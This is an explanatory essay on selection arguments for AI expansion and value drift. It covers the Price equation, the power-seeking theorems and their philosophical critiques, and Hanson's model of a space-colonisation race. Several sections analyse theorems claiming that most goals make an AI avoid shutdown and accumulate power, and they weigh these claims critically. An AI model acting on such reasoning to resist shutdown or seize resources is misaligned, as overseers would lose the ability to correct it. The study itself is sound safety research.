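# The development of evolutionary arguments about AI expansion and value drift

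## What a selection argument claims

According to evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence, competition among advanced AI systems, or among other minds that can copy themselves, will favour those that expand and gain influence. In many versions, the same competition will also wear away traits people value, from generosity to consciousness. The arguments use Darwin's logic and took their present form in the 1990s. A separate body of work on AI risk leads to much the same forecast, that systems which gather and keep resources will come to run a large part of the world.

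A selection argument predicts that a trait will become common because its bearers persist or spread more, whether or not anyone chose it. If some AI systems happen to gather resources and multiply while others do not, the ones that do will eventually make up most of the systems that exist. Another argument for AI expansion relies on the systems' own reasoning. A system with some goal, perhaps a harmless one, works out that money, computing power and its own continued operation would help it reach that goal. Writers on AI risk use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, and the power-seeking theorems state a version of it mathematically.

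The reasoning and selection routes to AI expansion fail under different conditions. If a designer builds a system with no reason to grab resources, the reasoning route is blocked for that system, but selection can still favor a rival's system that grows faster. Selection can't act in a world with one AI system and no copies, though that system might still reason its way to taking everything.

### Selection without biology

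The logic of selection does not depend on genes or living things. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, argued this in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), an essay he wrote around 1971 that was published after his death. He describes a row of flasks that hold the same solution at different concentrations. A chemist pours some of each flask into its own beaker, taking more from the more concentrated flasks. If the chemist then mixes the beakers, the average concentration is higher than it was across the flasks, although no drop of liquid has changed. Price wanted a "physical" definition of selection that leaves out preferences and decisions, and he counted both the rise and fall of firms and the breeding of animals as instances.

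Pouring happens once. For selection to go on changing a population, its results have to carry over from one round to the next. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which writers on AI usually restate like this:

1. **Variation.** The members of a population differ.
2. **Retention.** Later members resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. **Differential fitness.** Different variants persist and spread at different rates.

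Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent, design or behaviour persists and spreads compared with its rivals, not its strength or merit.

Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, pointed out that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance. Cultural transmission can satisfy them as well as genes can, so a firm that imitates a competitor's product provides a kind of retention. The principles also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. A selection argument therefore need not assume competition for a fixed stock of resources, though several authors in this line of work include it.

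Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin described experiments in which strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. Likewise, a claim that one kind of AI is fitter than another is incomplete unless it specifies the market and the laws involved.

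Selection can also work at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In a mould that Lewontin discussed, a mutant particle crowds out the normal one inside the organism, but an organism that contains only the mutant dies, so the mixture persists. For AI, the levels might be a model, the company that deploys it and the country where the company operates. A trait favoured at one level may be selected against at another. Lewontin cautioned that biologists had widely accepted selection above and below the level of the organism with almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to anyone who concludes that selection is happening in AI because the three principles could hold there.

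Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a trait will spread. *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces a 1985 passage that calls them "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection, but philosophers have found exceptions to both claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects. Variants that leave equal numbers of offspring but breed at different speeds will change in proportion, even though a count of offspring gives them the same fitness. Measuring fitness as a rate over time solves this problem, and is the sensible measure for software anyway. Stable mixtures are a harder problem for forecasters. Suppose each of two types spreads only while it is the rarer one. The types differ, they copy faithfully, and at most proportions one outgrows the other, yet the population settles at a stable balance. So an author who has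 shown that all three conditions hold for AI still has to show that the trait keeps its advantage once it is common.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are a test for whether selection can operate. For the size of its effect there is an equation, which goes back to Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, and which Price later extended from genetics to change of every kind. Give each member of a population a number *z* for the trait of interest, and let *w* be the number of successors it leaves in the next round, counting the member itself if it is still there. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

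Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The left side is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. The selection term is the covariance, Cov(w, z), divided by average fitness. The covariance is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The transmission term covers every change that does not come from a shift in proportions. In this term, Δz is the difference between a member and its own successors, and E is an average over the population.

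*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the two terms with a shopper choosing an apple. Three apples in a grocer's shop have quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. The shopper handles all three, which bruises them and lowers the quality of each by 0.05, and takes the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. Selection contributes a gain of 0.4, and transmission, which here is the bruising, contributes a loss of 0.05.

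The derivation takes two lines. The new average is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives the equation, because E(wz) − w̄E(z) is the definition of the covariance. The derivation uses no facts about the world, so the equation alone cannot forecast anything. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that critics have likened the equation to the footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer, and that the equation is useful for defining selection rather than predicting it. That seems right, so a prediction about AI needs a separate claim about which systems will grow faster, and why. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if one adds assumptions about what causes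 what.

For example, a population of 100 AI agents could be split evenly between two types. The expanding type uses its surplus to make more copies and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. The other type uses its surplus for something else and keeps its numbers steady, a factor of 1.0. If expanders are scored as *z* = 1 and the others as *z* = 0, the average of *z* is the expanders' share of the population. After one round there are 60 expanders and 50 others, so that share has risen from 50% to 60/110, or about 54.5%. The equation gives the same result. Average fitness is 1.1, the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, and 0.05/1.1 is a rise of about 4.5 percentage points. If copying is exact, no successor differs from its original, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

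If the rounds continue at the same rates, the ratio of expanders to others grows by a fifth each time, and the expanders reach 86% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If they begin at 1% instead, they are still below 6% after ten rounds and need about 25 to reach half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the selection term is largest at middle proportions, which is why the expanders' share grows slowly at first. A trait's rarity today is therefore weak evidence that it will stay rare.

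The steady type still has 50 members, while the rest of the population has grown. Its numbers fall only if something limits the total, such as energy or hardware. With room for just 100 agents, about 14 of the steady type would be left after ten rounds. Whether a selection argument implies that a type will disappear or only that it will become relatively insignificant therefore depends on whether the total is capped, which growth rates alone do not determine.

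Inexact copying can reverse the result. Suppose one in ten of the expanders' successors is the steady type. The transmission term is then −0.06/1.1, or −5.5 percentage points, which outweighs the gain from selection, and the expanders' share falls from 50% to 49.1%. Over many rounds it settles at 40%. If more than one in six successors were steady, the expanding type would almost disappear despite growing faster. Digital minds could copy themselves almost perfectly, so inexact copying may do little to counter selection among them.

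### Values and motives

Value drift is change over time in the values held by a lineage or a population of agents. (Biologists use "drift" alone for change due to chance, but value drift can have any cause.) It can occur through either term of the equation. When agents build successors that differ slightly from themselves, the lineage's values change through transmission. A population's values can also change without any agent changing, because the proportions of agents with different values shift. In the worked example, no agent revised its aims, yet the average shifted by 4.5 points in one round. Passing on values without error would stop the change within a lineage but not the change in proportions.

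Some value drift is welcome, as when a society loses its taste for cruelty. Value erosion is the narrower case in which competition removes traits or aims that people care about. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while everything of value disappears from them, so growing sophistication would not show that things were going well.

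An argument for value erosion requires, in addition to selection, a negative covariance between having the valued trait and leaving successors, meaning that the trait slows its bearers' growth. A trait that does not affect growth will keep its share, and one that happens to accompany something useful will spread with it. In Price's example, a prospector who picks out rocks for their visible gold also ends up with more silver where the two metals occur together. Customers who choose AI systems for their usefulness could likewise spread a trait they never looked for, good or bad.

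The equation has no term for motive. One agent may multiply because it wants power, another because its owner ordered it to, and a third because customers keep asking for more copies. If they grow at the same rate, they have the same effect on the population. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) similarly uses "selfish" for systems that tend to spread their own information at the expense of others, without implying conscious intent. Showing that an AI system sincerely lacks ambition therefore does not rebut a selection argument, and an ambitious system raises this concern only if it is good at growing.

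The two routes can work against each other. Suppose every agent, whatever its final values, reasons that it must expand to serve them, and all are equally good at expanding. Growth then no longer depends on final values, so the covariance between the two is zero and selection leaves the mix of values unchanged. One of the main disagreements among authors is how close real competitors would come to this case.

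### Precursors and main works

The idea that machines might evolve is almost as old as *On the Origin of Species*. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper article, *Darwin Among the Machines*, that people were "creating our own successors" and that usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec anticipated machines that would manage their own reproduction and improvement, and wrote that human DNA would by then have "lost the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition".

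The modern work begins with the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about the economics of uploads (working software copies of particular human brains) in 1994 and modelled a race to colonise space in 1998. Bostrom's essay followed in 2004. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described influence-seeking systems in 2019. Alexander Turner and colleagues published their power-seeking theorems, which belong to the reasoning route, in 2021. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied Lewontin's conditions directly to AI in 2023, and replies have continued into 2026.

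## What the power-seeking theorems prove

One argument for expecting AI to expand starts from a single agent that reasons about what would help it. Stephen Omohundro described the idea informally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attributes to both the claim that even if we know nothing about an advanced agent's ultimate goals, we should expect it to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources.

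Bostrom's version, instrumental convergence, contains two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources and survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which follows from the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are right, we can predict that a future system will seek power without knowing its final goal.

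A claim about a "wide range" of goals is hard to check without some way of counting goals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt in 2016. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes their model as a world of separate regions among which an agent allocates resources, with fixed rules that determine how each region changes and what resources the allocation yields at the next step. A result about such a world depends heavily on its rules. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked instead for conditions that many environments could meet. Most later work extends or attacks their paper, which reached its published form in 2021.

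### Policies and POWER

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The model has a finite set of states that the world can be in, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.) A reward function *R* attaches a number to every state, and a policy picks an action for every state. Rewards shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The value of following a policy from state *s* is then the expected discounted total

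E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

An optimal policy earns the highest possible value from every state. Write V(R, s) for that highest value. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Since V(R, s) measures how well an agent starting at *s* could do if its goal were *R*, they average it over many reward functions:

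POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(R, s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1, when the total reward grows without limit. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

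### Swapping the rewards

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches end state A and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can move to end state B, C or D and stay there for ever. The agent is very patient. Its discount factor γ is so close to 1 that rewards along the way hardly matter compared with those it collects in the end state, so its best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward.

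The symmetry argument shows that most reward functions send this agent right, and it goes like this:

1. Take any reward function that makes left the best choice. A must have the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B and leave everything else alone. B now has the highest reward, so right is the best choice.
3. No two reward functions turn into the same one under this swap, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.
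4. Do the same with A and C, and with A and D. Every reward function that favours left now has three partners that favour right.

If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers to the end states is equally likely. Six of them put the highest number at A, and the other eighteen put it at one of the other three states, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. The probability drops to 1/2 for an impatient agent, with γ near 0, because it looks only at the next state, where each direction has only one reward draw.

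With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the POWER of A is 1/2 and that of the junction is 3/4. The junction's POWER equals the probability of going right, but this match is specific to the even spread, where the chance that one more draw falls below a given number equals the number itself. The two quantities can also rank actions differently. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the action leading to the state with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time. That state gives access to one extra place to settle, but for most reward functions going there is a detour. This example also counters the suspicion that the results are true by definition. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had conceded that one of his first results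 was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

The published theorems generalise the fork from three end states against one to cases where the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, meaning that swapping pairs of states can fit the smaller set inside the larger. Any reward function has rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states, and at least as many of these favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what the paper means by "most", and it compares the result to a vote that the larger set cannot lose. The vote may still be close, and the paper leaves open how the margin grows with the number of available swaps. In the fork, three swaps give odds of three to one.

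For agents that discount the future, the copy has to match whole paths through the environment, a condition Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, only where the agent can end up matters, so the result applies much more widely. Its best-known consequence is that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, if the model represents shutdown as one state with no exit and the agent could come to rest in many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions over those outcomes therefore favour staying alive, although most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

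The inference is easy to overextend. For most reward functions, a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will not stay in that exact spot, but it may well pass through. Shutdown differs because the robot cannot leave that state. The authors also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They caution that their results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

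### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real system follows an optimal policy, and the definition of POWER can give odd results for agents that don't. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that you have the power to win. An agent that does not know how to reach the best outcomes in a region may have more usable power elsewhere.

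Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on some setting, which need not be a utility function. One of their examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so the procedure is "retargetable" from A to B, and five of the six settings produce B. The procedure does not maximise anything. A procedure that picks A whatever the setting is not retargetable, and the result does not apply to it. The swapping argument therefore requires an agent's choices to depend on its settings in the right way, but it does not require the agent to be intelligent. If B stands for the larger set of outcomes that an agent can reach by staying in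 operation, most settings lead to B.

Developers do not pick the settings themselves at random, and training pushes a system towards some goals and away from others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers an agent that has learned from some reward function and now faces a new situation in which it could shut down. In this set-up, one can swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could revisit repeatedly, without changing any of the rewards the agent received on its training data. The agent can collect the reward of the repeatable state many times but that of the shutdown state only once, so if it is sufficiently patient, the swap turns a preference for shutdown into a preference for carrying on. The argument from the fork then applies to the goals that fit the training data equally well.

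This is an improvement because it shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself rule out resistance to shutdown later. It is weaker as a prediction, because even if many goals fit the data equally well, a training process may be far more likely to produce some of them than others, and counting those goals does not show which are more likely.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

The philosophers who objected to the theorems mostly accept the mathematics. They dispute what follows from it.

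Gallow distinguishes two claims within instrumental convergence, since something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some of his opponents reply that the costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

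He then runs his own version of the test, in which an agent's desires are selected at random. Desires assign a number to each complete way the world could go. He assumes that each world has the same expected number, that the odds are symmetric above and below it, and that learning one number reveals nothing about the others. In a one-off decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, if he also assumes bell-shaped distributions, there is a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three options, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with *n* options, every act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% when there are three. In a series of decisions, he finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards acts that leave more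 choices open later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such.

These numbers are consistent with the theorems. The fork has four complete plans, one for each end state, and each is best with probability 1/4. The bias to the right appears only in the first step, because three of the four plans begin by going right. A one-off decision has no later steps in which resources or survival could help, so finding no bias towards them there is weak evidence about agents that plan ahead. Gallow's finding about later choices is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. He denies that it amounts to a drive for power, and his reasons have some merit. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent that prefers to keep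 options available need not want to make them as secure as possible.

Thorstad, who set out an earlier version of his critique in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asks how far agents would go to gain power. He notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A forecast of catastrophe requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not usually destroy every competitor.

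The theorems give little help here to the people who cite them. They do concern what an agent would do, not just what it would find useful, since an optimal policy already accounts for every cost in the reward function. But a proof that going right is optimal for three in four reward functions does not show how much harm those agents would accept to do so. Thorstad adds that the shutdown result belongs to a later stage of the argument. It helps explain why humans might fail to stop an agent with dangerous aims, but it does not show that the agent has such aims. POWER is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales. A defender could answer that an agent with mildly wrong goals that cannot be switched off is already a problem, because nobody can correct it. That is a fair reply, but it supports a much more modest conclusion than human disempowerment.

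### What the count is a count of

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If going left in the fork led to ten end states instead of one, the probability that left is optimal would rise from 25% to 10/13, or about 77%.

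He offers defenders two replies, both of which have problems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But then the number of states does not determine behaviour, and the argument that agents would find shutdown unattractive depended on that number.

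The second reply seems right, but it weakens the theorems more than it weakens the informal argument. Most goals that people worry about concern the outside world. An agent that wants paperclips would find every dream as useless as shutdown, while controlling factories would give it many outcomes that it would rank differently. Omohundro's reasoning still holds, but it now relies on an assumption about what agents' goals concern, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed not to need one.

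A related objection, from Thorstad, is that the number of rearrangements does not show how likely any of them is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes somebody who enjoys robbery and is repelled by kindness, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes multiplies the criminal rearrangements without making him more likely to have turned out a criminal. He argues that an AI system trained on reasonably well-selected data would be in the same position. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that they had chosen to treat all rearrangements alike, that some might be more likely in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. But they argued that it may still be hard to specify a reward function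 that creates no bad incentives. Christiano's forecast of influence-seeking systems uses a similar counting premise, so the objection applies to it too.

How far it reaches depends on how well training works, which no theorem can establish. Thorstad reports a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as evidence that modern systems understand more than their literal instructions. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. This is evidence against the view that an AI would be too crude to grasp what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act, since a model can describe the right thing to do in a conversation and still act differently during a long task.

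In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts are adequate.

### How much survives

Tarsney offers the most careful partial defence. He replaces reward functions with a broader model in which an agent moves through a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes. The agent's utility function is drawn from a distribution, and he assumes only that this distribution favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. A position in the tree gives an agent more power if it gives access to a wider set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

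If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent chooses that option with probability 1, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. With some idealisation, survival, free information and all-purpose resources all fit this pattern. Survival fits because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had not survived.

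Real choices rarely have this form, as Tarsney acknowledges, since nearly every option closes off something. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict even which of two options a random agent is more likely to prefer. His proof works for any number of outcomes, and an example with four shows why. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2 and gives the rest 1/6 each. Suppose good outcomes have a utility of 1 and bad ones 0. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option confers more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please,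 which is unknown if its goals are unknown.

The incompleteness matters less as power approaches the absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals. A good chance of near-total control should therefore tempt most agents, unless they already expect to do well or the attempt has serious downsides. Tarsney adds that anyone worried about catastrophe does not need precise odds, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming. But selection arguments are mostly about worlds with many agents, where none can hope for absolute power and pursuing it brings serious risks. In such worlds, Tarsney thinks, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

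### One agent, one lifetime

Every result so far concerns a single agent. A Markov decision process can include other agents only as part of the fixed rule that moves the world from one state to the next. A rival may respond to the agent's growth or seize what the agent leaves unclaimed, but the model does not treat it as a competitor with its own policy. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not formally understand whether or when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Tarsney shows that an agent can have power without disempowering others. If friends are ordering pizza and each is so deferential that any suggestion would be accepted, then every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and the theorems do not model that competition.

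The agent cannot copy itself either. The 3/4 in the fork is a share of reward functions, not of a population, and there is no second round in which agents that went right have more successors than agents that went left. Whether they would have more depends on how fast each type multiplies. POWER does not measure this, and an agent with many options might use none of them to copy itself.

The theorems also treat an agent's goals as fixed. A Markov decision process has one reward function throughout, and Tarsney assumes agents that are certain their utilities will not change. Researchers disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards doing so, while Ward, Semler and a co-author (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it. The answer matters for value drift within a lineage, but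 not for drift caused by one lineage outgrowing another.

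## Hanson's model of a race to colonise space

Robin Hanson's model predates the power-seeking theorems by about twenty years. It has many agents that copy themselves, compete for territory and differ in their values. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson works out what sort of colonist could still be at the outer edge of a civilisation that has been spreading between the stars for a very long time.

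Hanson wrote the paper for people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence. He complained that astronomers in that field relied on intuition about how advanced societies would behave. Some of those intuitions were already selection arguments, and they pointed to peaceful outcomes. Michael Papagiannis thought that the distances between stars would hold each civilisation to limited resources, so that only those able to give up material growth would survive, and the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman expected aggressive societies to destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could spread. Both arguments were about selection among whole civilisations, whereas Hanson looked at what happens among the colonies once a civilisation has begun to expand.

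### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is a nearly empty desert with "oases" such as stars. A seed flies to an oasis and starts a colony, which grows, turns its resources into a new batch of seeds and launches them towards oases further out. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way. A seed need not carry people. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter that presents the argument without equations, Hanson suggests that a seed could be anywhere from the size of a grain of pollen to that of a battleship, and might contain a single mind or the information to build trillions.

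Several assumptions turn this cycle into a contest. Colonists' values vary, or mutate enough to produce variety, and each colony can act independently. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so an oasis goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Technology has stopped improving, because colonists know the laws of physics and have explored the possible designs. Finally, the process has run for so many generations that selection has determined how colonists at the front behave.

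In the 2008 chapter, Hanson uses "personalities" to mean colonists' strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies. He says the approach depends on whether personalities vary enough, stay stable enough from one generation to the next, and compete for enough generations. Variation and stability are two of Lewontin's three conditions, and differences in speed supply the third, differential fitness.

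### One survivor per oasis

The main result concerns the leading edge, where almost every oasis ahead is still empty and any seed that survives its flight finds a home. Let a colony grow for a time *s* and then launch *N* seeds, where *N* is larger the longer it has waited. The seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, so the time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. If *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight on average, then each colony leaves

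G = N/A

surviving offspring. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. Hanson argues that the colonists at a stable front must be the ones whose choices make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or above.

Suppose a colony's capacity to launch seeds doubles every ten years, half of the remaining seeds fail with each light-year they fly, and seeds fly at half the speed of light. One lineage waits 100 years at each stop and then sends 1,024 seeds to oases 8 light-years away, of which four survive. Each generation takes 116 years, so the lineage advances at about 6.9% of the speed of light.

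A second lineage with the same technology leaves after 80 years, with 256 seeds. Only one survives, but a generation now takes 96 years and the lineage advances at 8.3% of the speed of light. After 10,000 years it is more than 140 light-years ahead of the first lineage. A lineage that waited slightly longer than 80 years would have a little over one survivor per colony, so it could pull ahead of the first lineage, multiply until it filled the territory in front, and become the new leading edge. This can happen again as long as any lineage at the front has surplus survivors to trade for speed.

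At a stable front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average to found a colony, so if an oasis launches 1,000 seeds, an average of 999 perish.

Each colony at the front of Hanson's model leaves one surviving successor on average, as does each member of any population of constant size, but the reasons differ. Ordinary populations stop growing because they run out of room. Hanson's colonists have ample room ahead, but they give up extra successors to travel faster. The example also shows that counting offspring is a misleading measure of fitness here. The slower lineage leaves four survivors per colony and the faster one leaves only one, yet the slower lineage cannot stay at the front.

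### What survives at the front

Losses this heavy make sturdier seeds extremely valuable. If the chance of failure is the same over every stretch of the journey, doubling a seed's "hardness" halves the rate of loss and reduces the number of seeds a colony must launch to its square root. A million seeds of double hardness, or a thousand of quadruple hardness, can then replace a trillion plain seeds. The colony should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed of double hardness as on a plain one.

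These ratios depend on the constant failure rate, which Hanson treats as a reference case. He admits that it fits badly with his simplifying assumption that colonists are indifferent to risk. Behind the front, where many oases are taken, these colonists would all rather keep flying than settle somewhere crowded, so no seed would land.

Hanson also describes the colonists as infinitely patient. A return that arrives in a million years is worth as much to them as one that arrives tomorrow, provided it keeps up with the wave of colonisation. Far from its origin, the wave keeps the same shape as it moves, so the value of landing a seed depends only on where it lands relative to the front. The same colonists can also be in a tremendous hurry, because a return that arrives further behind the front is worth less, however soon it arrives.

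Hanson shows that, if the failure rate is constant, colonists at the leading edge wait to launch until growth at their oasis is slowing. The same holds everywhere in a steadily travelling wave. The earlier numbers illustrate roughly why. A colony that is still doubling every decade can fly one light-year further for each extra decade it waits. If each stop also takes a fixed ten years for landing and setting up, hops of 8 light-years give an average speed of 7.5% of the speed of light, and hops of 16 light-years give 7.9%, so longer stays are worthwhile until growth slows.

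This implies that those of our descendants with the preferences selection favours would not leave the solar system in earnest until its economic growth, which has historically sped up, began to slow. The inference holds only if the first colonists already behave roughly like those at the front, which they might do by chance or because they want their descendants to be the ones selected.

### Behind the front

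Small differences in timing and luck accumulate, so most colonists fall behind the leading edge, and eventually most of the colonised universe lies far behind it. Hanson assumes that those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences. They still want to catch up, so they continue launching seeds, accept poorer oases and abandon any place where growth is too slow.

Colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth in the regions they passed through and leave resources that take a long time to exploit, much as a wildfire burns kindling and leaves thick trunks. The resources left behind might include most starlight and most of the matter in stars. Hanson thought this might reconcile a past wave of alien colonisation with what astronomers see. He cited a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. An empty sky would be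 equally expected if no wave had ever come. If a wave had passed, there should also be a wall of activity at some distance, a shortage of fast-growth resources nearby and debris from failed seeds. Hanson left the comparison with observations to others.

Hanson recognised that a slower wave with different preferences might follow the first and live on the resources it left unused. He called this perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. If the second wave started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first one's speed, it would reach about half the volume the first one did.

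In the 2008 chapter, Hanson adds that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the front. A few colonists left at such an oasis might stop racing and develop the place instead. Defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so they could hold it indefinitely and send seeds to deserted oases nearby. Regions behind the front would then be lively and full. The kinds of colonist that filled them would depend on choices that Hanson calls "somewhat arbitrary", because selection opposes them only weakly.

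This matters for value erosion because competition in the model is intense at the moving front, which is a thin shell around a much larger interior. If some colonists stay put, selection for speed has little effect on most of the colonised universe for a long time after the front has passed. Everyone in the interior descends from people who won the race, so their values are not a random sample, but they can still have aims that the race did not reward. Hanson supposes that even colonists at the front, who spend very little on luxuries, could find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

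### Personalities and coordination

Hanson leaves open what would be selected. Personalities might consist of fixed habits, such as launching seeds a certain number of years after landing. In that case, he says, the analysis might describe average behaviour well but would be poor at predicting how colonists adapt to crowding or bad oases. Alternatively, a few colonists might want to win the race above all else, and calculate the best way to do it. One or two of them would be enough, given sufficient generations. Expansion would then come from both selection and reasoning, because selection would spread the goal of winning and the colonists would work out how to achieve it.

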